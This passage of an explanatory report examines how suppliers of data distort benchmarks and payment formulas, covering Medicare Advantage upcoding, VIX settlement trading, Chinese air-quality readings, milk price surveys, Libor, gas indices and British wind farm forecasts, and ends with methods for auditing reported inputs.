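Plan B can offer more than three times as much in extra benefits without treating anyone better or more cheaply. A third plan with the top quality rating, a higher benchmark and Plan A's risk score would get a rebate of only 49 dollars. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts to curb costs*. An insurer that records diagnoses less aggressively than its rivals risks losing members to them.

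### The same people under two payers

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, looked at everyone on Medicare in a county together, whether their coverage was private or traditional. Different people choose each type of coverage, so comparing average risk scores between the two would not show how much of the difference comes from how diagnoses are recorded.

Suppose a county has 10,000 people on Medicare, with an average risk score of 1. If 1,000 of them move to private insurers, the averages on each side may change, but the county's average should stay at 1 because the people are the same. If those 1,000 were of average health and their new insurers record enough extra diagnoses to raise their scores by 10 percent, the county's average rises to 1.01. Healthier people favouring one side or the other would not cause that increase, so Geruso and Layton measured how counties' average scores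 changed as private enrolment grew.

Researchers found that private plans generated risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), which describes an earlier version of the research, reports that the highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned plans.

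The method would give a wrong result if counties where private enrolment grew fastest were also getting sicker faster. But researchers who used other methods also found higher scores. MedPAC cites Jacobs and Layton (2025), who followed people as they switched from traditional to private Medicare and put the difference at 18.6 percent in 2021. It also cites Meyers and colleagues (2025), who tracked patients whose primary care doctors joined corporate practices. These patients' risk scores were 25 percent higher after two years and 35 percent higher after five, although they used no more care and their prescription-based scores did not rise.

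### Thorough diagnosis or false diagnosis

None of these comparisons shows that the extra diagnoses are false. A doctor in traditional Medicare usually earns the same for a visit whether the claim lists one chronic condition or four, so doctors leave many real conditions off the claim. Insurers can argue that they are only recording conditions patients already had.

CMS would overpay under the current model even if insurers were completely honest. Suppose traditional Medicare has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a condition that raises their yearly cost from 10,000 to 14,000 dollars, but doctors record it for only half of them. A regression on the recorded diagnosis counts the other 100 as patients without the condition, so it sets the basic payment at 10,444 dollars and the supplement for the diagnosis at 3,556. An insurer with an identical group of patients that correctly records all 200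 cases collects about 11.16 million dollars, although their care would cost traditional Medicare 10.8 million. An input audit would find nothing wrong, yet CMS has overpaid by 3.3 percent because it trained the model on data in which half the cases were recorded and applied it to data in which all of them were.

The extra diagnoses affect the payer's budget in much the same way whether or not they are true. Their accuracy matters a great deal for deciding whether anyone has misreported, and the evidence on it is mixed. MedPAC describes a 2025 comparison by Oseran and colleagues, who used medical records and laboratory results and found that diabetes was more common among private members, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that insurers' data listed obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare's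 did, and one stage of kidney disease 56 percent more often. Private members therefore don't seem to have more obesity or kidney disease. But a doctor in traditional Medicare can easily leave obesity off a claim, so the gap in the records could still consist mostly of true diagnoses.

The health department's inspector general found clearer errors. In at least 30 contracts, auditors checked diagnoses of types they considered high-risk, and medical records did not support 70 percent of the diagnoses checked. One group consisted of acute strokes listed in a doctor's record but not in any hospital record. Ninety-six percent of these diagnoses were wrong, and the patient generally had a history of stroke instead, which adds nothing to the payment. Auditors chose these categories because they expected problems, so the 70 percent figure cannot be applied to insurers' diagnoses as a whole.

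Two practices produce many of the diagnoses in dispute. In a health risk assessment, a nurse or doctor asks a member about their health, sometimes on a home visit arranged by the insurer. In a chart review, the insurer's staff search medical records for conditions that doctors left off their claims. MedPAC looked for diagnoses that came only from these two practices, with no other record of a doctor or hospital treating the condition that year. It estimates that these diagnoses brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, about half of the total effect of more intensive recording.

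A stable condition might need no treatment for a year, so some of these diagnoses are probably genuine. But several lawsuits allege that insurers search charts for diagnoses to add and ignore evidence that earlier ones were wrong. That would be selective reporting even if every added diagnosis were true. MedPAC also says some insurers and their contractors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money.

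### The 2026 estimate and the insurers' replies

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend 76 billion dollars, or 14 percent, more on members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. More intensive recording of diagnoses adds 22 billion. Favourable selection adds 57 billion, because people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Without these two effects, private plans would cost about 3 billion dollars less than traditional Medicare. The widely quoted 76 billion is therefore a poor measure of manipulation, and even the 22 billion includes honest diagnoses.

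To estimate how differences in recording diagnoses affect risk scores, MedPAC compares members of private Medicare plans with people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that the two groups are equally healthy on average and attributes any remaining difference in scores to recording. The estimate would be too high if the private-plan members were sicker than their counterparts, and too low if they were healthier. MedPAC reports that matching on further characteristics made little difference.

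The insurance industry disputes the result. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which CMS leaders estimate the difference in recording at only 1.5 to 2 percent. MedPAC's figure is 10 percent before CMS's standard reduction in private plans' scores and about 4 percent after it. If the lower estimate is comparable with the 4 percent, the cost of extra recording would be roughly 8 to 12 billion dollars instead of 22 billion. The dispute concerns only the smaller part of the 76 billion.

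An industry statement in *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's, 2026) also objects that MedPAC ignores the programme's "superior value" to members and taxpayers. Such value may be a reason to pay private plans more, but it does not show whether their risk scores are accurate. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* describes the industry's response as an advocacy campaign to discredit MedPAC's findings.

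MedPAC's estimates change considerably as new data arrive. In March 2025 it projected that private plans' scores would be 16 percent too high that year, before CMS's reduction. A year later it lowered that estimate to 12 percent, mainly because scores had grown more slowly and a new payment model had worked better than MedPAC had assumed.

### What Medicare has changed

CMS's oldest remedy is to cut every private plan's risk scores by the same percentage, currently 5.9 percent. Like the single correction in the hospital example, this cut is too large for some plans and too small for others. According to MedPAC, plans covering 16 percent of members recorded so few extra diagnoses in 2024 that the cut left them underpaid. Eight organisations had scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain after the cut.

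In its new payment model, V28, CMS removed diagnoses that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did, or limited how much they add to a payment. For example, the plans that recorded diagnoses most intensively had reported diabetes with acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare. V28 pays the same amount for diabetes with acute complications, chronic complications or none, so an insurer no longer gains by reporting a more serious form. This is close to Michael Geruso's advice in the University of Texas at Austin article to give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. The researchers in Kenya followed the same principle when they reduced the weight on text messages.

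CMS introduced V28 in three steps from 2024 and has used it for the whole payment since 2026. MedPAC calculated 2024 risk scores under both models and found that private plans' scores were 18 percent too high under the old model and 9 percent too high under V28. The excess fell by an average of 11.5 points for organisations whose scores were 20 to 25 percent too high under the old model, and by 5.5 points for those whose scores were 10 to 15 percent too high.

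These results come from the first year, before insurers had much time to adapt. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for their response to the new incentives. When CMS last removed diagnoses in this way, the recording of diagnoses grew faster between 2014 and 2015, as the change was taking effect. Insurers also adjusted their bids enough to bring rebates to a record average of $222 per member per month in 2026, despite the full switch to V28.

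CMS has also expanded its audits, which compare diagnoses with medical records after the insurer has received the money. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year, instead of about 60, and increase its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000. In September 2025, however, a federal court in Texas struck down CMS's 2023 rule for extrapolating from audited members to a whole contract. Extrapolation largely determines how much an insurer can lose in an audit. If CMS checks 200 of the 50,000 members in a contract and finds an average of 100 dollars in unsupported payments per member, it can recover 20,000 dollars without extrapolation and 5 million dollars with it.

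In January 2026 CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that an insurer has not linked to a specific visit, starting with payments for 2027. Insurers could still search their members' charts, but they would have to link each diagnosis they added to a recorded visit. MedPAC goes further and recommends excluding all diagnoses that come from health risk assessments. It says that excluding those from chart reviews would fit the same approach.

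### Trading at the VIX settlement

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate over the next 30 days. The exchange operator Cboe calculates it with a fixed formula from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Traders can buy futures on the VIX, which pay out according to a settlement value that Cboe computes on the morning they expire. Bloomberg View's *VIX manipulation!?* (2017) explains that this value comes from an auction in S&P 500 options.

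The formula uses out-of-the-money options, which would be worthless if they expired at today's share prices. When the S&P 500 is at 2,000, for example, an option to sell the index at 1,000 pays only if the index falls by more than half. Few people trade options like this one, yet the formula divides each option's price by the square of its strike price, the price at which its holder can buy or sell. A one-cent change in this option's price therefore counts four times as much as the same change for an option with a strike price of 2,000. Under Duffie and Dworczak's theory, trades that are so cheap to distort would get very little weight.

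Suppose a trader holds 10,000 VIX futures, each paying $1,000 per point. If the trader overpays by $1 million for options in the auction and raises the settlement value by half a point, the futures pay an extra $5 million. This is real-action manipulation because every option trade is genuine.

Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, looked for signs of manipulation in data from January 2008 to April 2015, according to Newswise's *Study uncovers large scale volatility index VIX manipulation*. They found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options that enter the VIX formula, and that it jumped more for options with more influence on the result.

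Bloomberg's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports a plausible innocent explanation from Cboe, which argues that traders buy options to replace their expiring VIX futures. An investor who wants to stay protected against turbulent markets could do this by buying the options in the VIX formula in roughly the proportions the formula uses. Such hedging would also produce a surge of trading in the same options at the same time, with more trading in the influential ones, so the basic pattern alone isn't enough to tell a hedger from a manipulator.

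Griffin and Shams ran further tests to distinguish manipulation from other explanations. They compared options to buy with options to sell, and examined how many contracts remained open around the settlement. They also looked at a similar European contract, whose investors should have much the same reasons to replace expiring futures but which uses an entirely different settlement procedure. They concluded that the results fit manipulation rather than ordinary hedging or traders gathering at the auction because others would be there. They had no evidence of any trader's intentions.

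Cboe rejected that conclusion. Its chairman and president answered the claims in an open letter in April 2018, according to CAIA (2018), a professional body for investment analysts. After the index dropped suddenly at a December settlement, a Cboe executive told Bloomberg that the settlement value uses actual trade prices, while the ordinary VIX uses the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes. If buyers offer $1.00 for an option and sellers ask $1.20, the ordinary index uses $1.10. If many sellers accept $1.00, the settlement value comes out lower without any manipulation.

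Other researchers tested whether the index looked distorted. They predicted the VIX from recent movements in share prices, then examined 234 expiry days between 2008 and April 2018. The settlement value was unusually far from the prediction on about 4 percent of those days, roughly what chance would produce. But predictions from the previous day's data have their own errors, which could easily mask a distortion of half a point. The researchers accepted that detecting brief distortions around the auction would require intraday data. Their results count against large, lasting manipulation of the VIX, but not against a brief distortion, which could be worth millions to someone with enough futures.

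### Chinese air-quality readings before and after automation

China's central government used pollution to judge local officials' performance, so the officials had a stake in air-quality readings even though no tariff depended on them. Local staff also helped produce the figures. The government then installed monitors that sent their readings automatically, and cities switched to them on different dates.

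In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) compared pollution readings from just before and just after each city replaced its monitoring system. Real pollution varies with traffic, industry and weather, but there is no reason to expect it to jump on the day of the replacement. It might do so by coincidence in one city, but this would be unlikely to happen in many cities with different replacement dates.

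Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, a true level of 135 had been reported as 100, about a quarter too low. The increase tended to be larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, which suggests that the old figures had made them underestimate the danger.

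The comparison largely rules out a real change in air quality, but it is less able to rule out an effect of the change in instruments. A new monitor may read higher than an old one even if nobody has altered a figure, and poorer cities may have had older or badly maintained equipment. Running both systems side by side for a few months, with the old readings still under local control, would not settle the matter, because staff who knew about the comparison would have a reason to report honestly. A better test would have independent technicians, like those in the Gujarat trial, operate the old instruments.

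## Enforcement cases in milk, interest rates, gas and wind power

Contracts, invoices and private messages have helped investigators expose distorted data behind milk prices, interest rates and gas prices. British wind farms' forecasts came under suspicion after journalists analysed public market records. All four cases concern simple formulas, not trained models, and in most of them the intent of the people who supplied the data is still disputed.

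### Milk powder and farmers' pay

In much of the United States, federal rules set minimum prices for the milk that dairy farmers sell. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) surveys wholesale prices for butter, cheese, dry whey and nonfat dry milk, and converts the averages into milk prices, as USDA's *Milk in the Northeast and Other Marketing Areas* explains. For nonfat dry milk, USDA subtracts a "make allowance", the assumed cost of turning raw milk into powder, from the average price. The formula treats 100 pounds of skim milk as containing 9 pounds of nonfat solids, so when the average powder price falls by 10 cents a pound, the skim milk price falls by about 90 cents per 100 pounds.

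DairyAmerica, a marketing group owned by dairy cooperatives, was the largest US seller of nonfat dry milk, so its reports counted heavily in the average. For example, if it sold half of the surveyed powder and included old contracts at 90 cents a pound for 40 percent of its volume when the market price was $1.50, the average would fall by 12 cents and the skim milk price by about $1.07 per 100 pounds.

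DairyAmerica's incentive was less clear. Its member cooperatives sold milk for their farmers, who wanted a high price, but they also made powder from that milk, so a low price reduced their costs. In 2006 DairyAmerica signed a long-term contract with the New Zealand dairy company Fonterra, shortly before a shortage pushed up powder prices. Ralph Douglas White, a former director of sales at DairyAmerica, said in a court declaration that accurate reports would have raised the price of raw milk and caused the cooperatives large losses on powder sold through Fonterra. If he was right, the contract gave DairyAmerica a reason to report the low price of the powder sold under it.

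USDA's rules excluded sales whose price had been fixed 30 days or more before the transaction, because the survey was meant to measure current prices. Between April 2006 and April 2007, DairyAmerica nevertheless reported prices from long-term contracts. Customers had paid these prices, so the reports would have matched the invoices. To identify the excluded sales, an auditor also had to check when the parties had agreed on each price.

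The shortage made the distortion visible because powder prices on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange soared in the summer of 2006, while the average from USDA's statistics service did not keep up. According to Dairy Herd Management's *Are Dairy Farmers Getting Their Fair Share?*, the Wisconsin dairy publication The Milkweed reported in March 2007 that DairyAmerica was submitting low figures. The statistics service's survey also disagreed with prices from USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service. Ag Proud reports that a USDA audit then found some survey prices as much as a dollar a pound below comparable Marketing Service prices.

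USDA calculated that the errors had cost farmers about 50 million dollars in one year. The Milkweed estimated that damages could be up to 1 billion dollars. Part of the gap may be because the farmers' lawsuit went back to January 2002. But at USDA's rate, losses over that whole period would have totaled only about 250 million dollars, so the higher estimate requires much larger distortions than USDA found.

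Farmers sued in 2009, and in 2019 the court approved a $40 million settlement. The farmers' lawyer had estimated that up to 40,000 farmers could be affected, which would make the average payment $1,000 before legal fees. USDA was immune from the lawsuit.

DairyAmerica acknowledged the misreporting but said it was an innocent mistake. Andrew Novakovic, a dairy economist at Cornell University, thought it plausible that the company's board was "just inept". White disputed this. He said he had told the chief executive that long-term contracts did not belong in the reports, and that the chief executive had replied that export sales should be included regardless of the instructions.

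Two other former employees made more serious allegations. One said that the company kept a second set of export figures based on fake invoices with lower prices. The other said that the chief executive picked out particular sales, usually high-priced ones, and told her to report them a week late. Dairy Herd Management reports that DairyAmerica denied keeping a second set of books, citing a forensic accounting analysis. Because of the settlement, these claims were never tested at trial.

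### Changes to the milk survey

Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring electronic price reporting, and the Agricultural Marketing Service took over the survey in 2012. USDA now publishes the results every Wednesday and each year validates the plants that report. These changes make prices easier to check but do not deal with the other numbers in the formula.

The make allowance is one of those numbers, and manufacturers gain when it goes up. USDA left it unchanged from 2008 until 2025. USDA proposed raising the allowance for nonfat dry milk from 16.78 to 22.68 cents a pound, enough to lower the skim milk price by about 53 cents per 100 pounds. The final increase was slightly larger. Manufacturers had a fair case that their costs had risen, but the surveys of those costs were voluntary, so an efficient plant could raise the average by not taking part. In July 2025 Congress provided money for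 mandatory cost surveys every two years. These should make selective reporting harder, although a plant could still overstate its costs.

USDA also changed the cheese series. The survey used to cover cheddar in 40-pound blocks and 500-pound barrels, but since June 2025 the formula has used only the blocks. USDA argued that using a single product would lead to more orderly marketing. The change also gives each seller of blocks more weight. If blocks and barrels had equal volumes, a company that sold only blocks and accounted for 10 percent of the combined volume would now account for 20 percent of the average.

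### Libor submissions

Libor averaged the middle half of the rates at which a panel of large banks said they could borrow from one another. Because banks made few such loans, they often had to estimate these rates.

Leaving out the highest and lowest answers limits one bank's influence on Libor but doesn't remove it. If 16 banks' honest answers run from 5.01 to 5.16 percent in steps of 0.01, Libor is the average of the middle eight, 5.085 percent. If the bank at 5.12 lowers its answer by 0.01, Libor falls by an eighth of that amount. If it submits 5.00 instead, its answer is dropped, but a lower one takes its place among the middle eight, and Libor falls to 5.075. The bank at 5.16 could cause the same fall by submitting 5.00, even though its honest answer would not have counted in the average.

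On contracts worth 100 billion dollars, a change of 0.01 percentage points in the interest rate comes to 2.5 million dollars over three months. In messages, one Barclays trader put the gain from such a movement at about 2 million.

Regulators found two kinds of distortion. In the first, traders asked the staff who submitted interest rates to choose figures that favoured the traders' positions. In September 2006, for example, a Barclays trader in New York asked the bank's submitter to help keep three-month Libor at 5.39 percent for a few days because of a large position. Such requests could be for higher or lower rates.

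The second kind came during the financial crisis, when banks understated their borrowing costs to avoid looking weak. Trimming does not protect against this, because if all 16 banks lower their answers by 0.10, Libor falls by 0.10.

In March 2008 the Bank for International Settlements reported that the available data did not support the claim that banks were manipulating their Libor quotes for profit. The Wall Street Journal raised doubts about Libor in April, but in October the International Monetary Fund judged that dollar Libor still appeared to be an accurate measure of a typical bank's borrowing costs. That same year, a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was not posting an honest rate. Manipulation was hard to detect with statistical tests, partly because there were few real loans to compare with the submissions, but messages and interviews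 gave regulators usable evidence.

Barclays agreed to pay about 450 million dollars to US and British authorities in June 2012, and UBS agreed to pay about 1.5 billion in December. Prosecutors also charged individual traders, but most of the resulting convictions have been overturned.

### Why the convictions fell

US courts have overturned or vacated all ten of the country's Libor convictions. In a leading decision in 2022, an appeals court cleared two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the bank's submissions were false. If a bank could have borrowed at 5.38, 5.39 or 5.40 percent, any of the three was a true submission, even if the bank chose 5.38 to help a trader. In the terms used for reported prices, such a choice was closer to selective reporting than to false reporting.

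British courts had quashed eight of nine convictions by 2026. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court allowed the appeals of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo because the trial judges had told the juries that a rate submission was automatically dishonest if the submitter had taken any account of the bank's commercial interests. The juries should have decided for themselves whether the submissions were genuine. The Supreme Court also said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

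Accounts also differ on who wanted the lower rates during the crisis. Jerry del Missier, a former Barclays executive, told Parliament in 2012 that he had received instructions to lower the bank's submissions and understood that senior officials wanted this. Robert Diamond, the former chief executive, denied telling his deputies to report false rates. If officials did press for lower rates, the authorities also had an interest in where the rate was set.

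The overturned convictions show how hard it is to punish manipulation when the rule requires an opinion, but they do not show that Libor was accurate. Investigators can check a bank's report of a loan at 5.38 percent against the loan agreement, but they can check its claim that it could have borrowed at that rate only against other opinions and what its staff wrote to one another.

### Rates based on real loans

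Banks stopped submitting rates for dollar Libor in June 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates the main replacement, SOFR, as the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans secured by US government debt. These loans exceed a trillion dollars a day. The British equivalent, SONIA, uses overnight loans without collateral and averages the rates in the middle half by volume.

A trader who wanted to move either rate would need to arrange real loans, and a few extreme loans would barely move SOFR. Real-action manipulation is still possible, but the change makes it expensive, much as the theory of benchmark design recommends.

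Libor was meant to rise when banks looked weak, but its replacement, SOFR, need not, because lenders hold government debt as security and face little risk if the borrowing bank fails. SOFR can also jump for reasons unrelated to manipulation. In September 2019, a cash shortage in the market more than doubled it in a day, to 5.25 percent.

### Invented gas trades

Many US gas contracts in the early 2000s used prices from trade publications. Traders voluntarily told the publications, by telephone or e-mail, how much gas they had bought or sold and at what price. The publications combined these reports with their editors' judgement to produce an index for each delivery point.

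A company that reports invented gas trades to a price index can choose their volume, and therefore their weight in the average. If honest traders report 100 units at $5.00, and a company with contracts to sell at the index price adds 25 fictitious units at $5.20, the average rises to $5.04. On contracts for 10 million units, those 4 cents would bring in an extra $400,000. Reporting 50 fictitious units would raise the average by nearly 7 cents without making any reported price more extreme. A publication that checked only for unusual prices could miss the extra volume.

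Some traders invented trades, while others altered the prices or volumes of real ones. Their employers often held contracts that depended on the same indices, and traders' bonuses could depend on the profits. Traders therefore tried to push an index up or down depending on those contracts, whereas milk processors had a standing interest in a low price for raw milk.

The practice came to light during investigations into the energy crisis in California and neighbouring states. In October 2002 two large traders, Dynegy and American Electric Power, disclosed that employees had given false information to publications. In March 2003 the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas markets, reported that five companies had admitted their employees had done this.

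The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, imposed a series of civil penalties:

| Company | Date of settlement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dynegy and West Coast Power | December 2002 | $5 million |
| El Paso | March 2003 | $20 million |
| Williams | July 2003 | $20 million |
| Duke Energy | September 2003 | $28 million |
| American Electric Power | January 2005 | $30 million |

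American Electric Power's total came to 81 million dollars once it had settled with the Justice Department and FERC as well.

These penalties are poor measures of the harm to gas buyers. The derivatives regulator could punish false reporting and attempted manipulation without proving that an index had moved, and companies usually settled without admitting or denying its findings. Measuring the effect would require reconstructing what each index would have been with honest reports, including which trades an editor would have discarded. Gas buyers spent years suing over their losses, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal gas law did not bar their claims under state competition law. The court did not decide how much the false reports had cost them.

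The investigations also led many companies to stop reporting to the publications, since reporting was voluntary and a mistake could now bring a penalty. That left fewer trades in the indices and gave each remaining reporter more weight. In July 2003 FERC kept reporting voluntary but issued standards for companies that chose to report, partly to persuade those that had stopped to resume.

### Forecasts from British wind farms

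Britain's electricity network cannot always carry all the power that wind farms produce, so the system operator pays some of them to reduce their output. Before each half-hour, a wind farm submits a physical notification, its best estimate of what it will generate. If the operator tells it to stop, its payment is roughly

payment = price × (notified output − reduced output)

A wind farm that could generate only 100 megawatt-hours but notifies the operator of 110 is paid for 10 that it would never have produced. At 60 pounds per megawatt-hour, it gains 600 pounds. The full overstatement counts towards its payment because the operator does not average its notification with anyone else's.

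Overstating costs the wind farm almost nothing, because the charge that the market rules provide for inaccurate notifications is set at zero. The main restraints are therefore the legal duty to give a best estimate and the risk that someone will compare the notifications with metered output. NESO (2026), the company that now operates Britain's electricity system, notes that some market participants would prefer a real charge to a written standard.

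After receiving a tip, Bloomberg (2024) analysed 30 million market records from 2018 to June 2023 and compared each wind farm's forecasts with its output when it was not being paid to cut back. Energy Voice reports that 40 of the 121 wind farms overstated their output by at least 10 percent on average, and 27 of those by at least 20 percent.

Bloomberg estimated that the 40 wind farms were overpaid by 51 million pounds, or about 230,000 pounds a year each. The estimate assumes that they exaggerated their forecasts as much when they were paid to cut back as at other times. This is the weakest step, because nobody can observe what a stopped turbine would have generated. The true overpayment would be higher if some operators exaggerated only when they expected to be told to stop, and lower if their forecasts were more accurate in the strong winds that cause most of the congestion.

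Random weather errors should roughly cancel over five years, so a persistent overstatement of 10 percent needs another explanation. It could be fraud, but the forecasting model might simply ignore worn turbine blades or the way one turbine takes wind from the next. An operator with such a model would have little financial reason to fix it.

### The outcome of the forecast inquiry

Ofgem, the energy regulator, opened an inquiry on the day the Bloomberg report appeared. It promised enforcement if it found "egregious action or market abuse", according to City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions*. Ofgem also asked the system operator to look into the matter, and the operator then increased its monitoring. No public penalty for exaggerated forecasts is known to have followed.

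The system operator, National Grid ESO, had been measuring the problem since October 2023, a few months before the Bloomberg report. Its *2-Step process to improve Physical Notification inaccuracies* (2024) described widespread inaccuracy that was growing more severe and more costly. Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce reported that Angus MacNeil, who chaired the parliamentary committee on energy, had complained about the lack of a checking mechanism. The operator now proposed to set accuracy standards, warn wind farms that missed them and eventually report persistent offenders to Ofgem.

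Scottish Renewables, a trade body, objected that three weeks was too short to examine the draft standards, and some of its members wanted any new requirements to go through the formal procedure for changing the grid code.

NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026) sets out the two measures now in use. Net error adds up the differences between notified and metered output over a month, so overstatements and understatements cancel. Absolute error adds up the sizes of those differences, regardless of direction. If a wind farm with a capacity of 100 overstates by 10 in one period and understates by 10 in the next, its net error is zero and its absolute error is 10 percent. If it overstates by 10 both times, both errors are 10 percent. Absolute error makes the network harder to run, but overpayment results mainly from net error.

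For wind, the limits are 3 percent for net error and 9.4 percent for absolute error. The average wind unit has come much closer to both:

| Year | Mean net error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.95% | 14.03% |
| 2024 | 5.03% | 11.28% |
| 2025 | 3.36% | 9.10% |

The number of units whose typical month met the net limit rose from about 107 to 162. Part of the improvement came before formal monitoring began in March 2025, after the press reports and the operator's first warnings. The figures show that many of the units' operators could have produced better forecasts, but not whether they stopped cheating or bought better software.

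The standard is also looser than it sounds because NESO measures errors as a share of available capacity. An earlier version used actual output, but NESO changed it after feedback. A wind farm that produces 30 percent of its capacity and overstates that output by 10 percent has a net error of only 3 percent, so it could meet the limit and still be among the 40 that Bloomberg identified.

In June 2026 NESO proposed extending the standards to solar farms, gas plants, batteries and other sources, with monitoring to start in October. It also proposed excluding periods in which it had instructed a unit to change its output. Wind companies had asked for this exclusion, which is reasonable because the meter then no longer shows what the unit would have done by itself. But those are the periods in which a wind farm profits from overstating its forecast output. An operator that could predict them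 might exaggerate when it expected to be paid to stop, submit accurate forecasts the rest of the time, and still pass the test.

### Ofgem's penalties for excessive prices

Ofgem has made two wind farms pay for breaches connected with reducing output, but neither case resulted from the forecast inquiry. Both concerned the price in the payment formula rather than the quantity, which was the subject of Bloomberg's findings.

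Dorenell, a Scottish wind farm owned by the French company EDF, agreed to pay 5.53 million pounds shortly after the Bloomberg report. Beatrice, an offshore wind farm off northern Scotland, later agreed to pay 33.14 million. Ofgem (2024) found that Beatrice had charged too much to cut its output, partly because its prices did not properly reflect the money it saved by not generating. Beatrice has a government contract that guarantees it a fixed price for its power, and when the market price is higher, it must pay back the difference on what it generates. If the market price is 20 pounds above the guaranteed price, stopping saves it 20 pounds per megawatt-hour, so it should charge the system operator correspondingly less.

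Both companies accepted that they had broken the rules but said it was unintentional. Bloomberg had separately found exaggerated forecasts at both wind farms, by about 26 percent at Dorenell, according to Energy Voice, and by 6 to 10 percent at Beatrice from September 2021 to July 2022, according to Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* (2024). Ofgem's penalties do not confirm those figures, because a wind farm can charge too much even when its forecast is accurate. Ofgem's *Investigation into Moray Offshore Windfarm (East) Limited's compliance with the TCLC* also concerns prices, under the same licence condition.

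### Which cases come to light

In the milk, Libor, gas and wind cases, somebody noticed a problem, and how they noticed it affects which kinds of manipulation are on record. Figures from the milk survey differed from those of an exchange and another USDA series. In the wind case, Bloomberg could compare the forecasts with metered output. Where nobody else measures the same thing, as with the efficient cost of running a power network, a similar distortion could last much longer.

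The farmers alleged that DairyAmerica had misreported since 2002, but outsiders became suspicious only in 2006, when market prices soared far above those in the old contracts. When contract and market prices were close, the same practice would have barely moved the average and would have been hard to detect. Investigators are therefore more likely to catch misreporting when the distortion suddenly grows or when employees describe it in writing.

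Besides leaving out successful manipulators, the record may include companies that made honest mistakes and settled to avoid a trial.

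## Auditing and redesigning the inputs

The misreporting of milk powder prices was discovered partly because two official price series differed. An authority can look for such mismatches before it publishes a price, starting with the reports that would do the most damage if they were false.

### An input audit, step by step

An auditor starts by listing every number in the formula, along with the record it comes from, who else has a copy of that record, and what the number's supplier gains when the formula's output changes. For a drug maker's average price, the records are sales ledgers, shipping papers and rebate contracts, and customers have copies of most of them. The list should also include numbers that nobody files every quarter, such as the fixed margin, because someone supplied the evidence for those too. Suppliers' incentives change, so the auditor needs to see any new contract whose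 value depends on the price.

Next, the auditor recomputes the output without each reporter in turn. The three drug makers in the first example had an average price of 10.50 dollars. Without Maker A, which has a weight of 0.6, the average would be 11.25, a difference of 75 cents. Suppose A overstates its price by 50 cents. The average rises to 10.80 dollars, but the figure without A is still 11.25, so the difference shrinks to 45 cents. A looks less influential because its false price is closer to its rivals' prices. This step shows how much the result depends on A, but not whether A is honest.

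A fitted line has the same problem. The table uses the four honest network companies and the invented one, which has 240,000 customers and costs of 60 million dollars.

| Return left out | Slope, dollars per customer |
|---|---|
| None | 124 |
| Honest, 100,000 customers | 125 |
| Honest, 200,000 customers | 127 |
| Honest, 300,000 customers | 132 |
| Honest, 400,000 customers | 144 |
| Invented, 240,000 customers | 100 |

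Leaving out the invented company changes the slope by 24 dollars, and leaving out the largest honest one changes it by 20, so an auditor who looked only at the size of the change would suspect both. The direction of the change is more useful, because every company gains from a steeper line and only the invented one makes it steeper.

The auditor then compares the reports with data that the reporters don't control, such as exchange prices or customers' accounts. Two sources rarely match because they define prices and dates differently, so a change in the gap between them can be more informative than its size. If a maker's figure has been 4 percent below its distributors' for years and is suddenly only 1 percent below, the auditor should investigate the change.

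The auditor next checks a random sample of individual records. If 2 percent of a company's invoices are false, a random sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance. Sampling invoices this way is likely to miss a single large false one. If one invoice in a thousand is false but accounts for a fifth of the total value, 50 random invoices will include it only 5 percent of the time. An auditor who instead picks 50 random dollars of sales and checks the invoice behind each will almost certainly find it.

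To find an omitted rebate, the auditor has to start from the customers' records and check whether each rebate appears in the company's return, because a sample from the company's own list can't include what the company left out.

The last step is to publish corrections. When A overstates its price by 50 cents, it earns an extra 180,000 dollars, and its two rivals, who did nothing wrong, earn an extra 120,000 dollars between them. A penalty that only takes back A's gain leaves buyers 120,000 dollars out of pocket. With a corrected price, buyers can at least work out what they overpaid, although reopening settled contracts may cost more than the error.

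### Whether a few records decide the result

With thousands of records, an auditor cannot leave out every possible group. Checking every set of four records out of 400 would take more than 33 years at one second each, according to Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They developed a shortcut for finding the small group whose removal would change a conclusion most:

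1. Run the analysis once on all the data.
2. Give each record an influence score, which approximates how far the result would move without it.
3. Sort the scores and add up the largest ones in one direction until the total is enough to change the conclusion.
4. Remove those records and run the analysis again.

For a line through zero, the influence of one company on the slope is approximately

(customers × distance from the line) / sum of (customers²)

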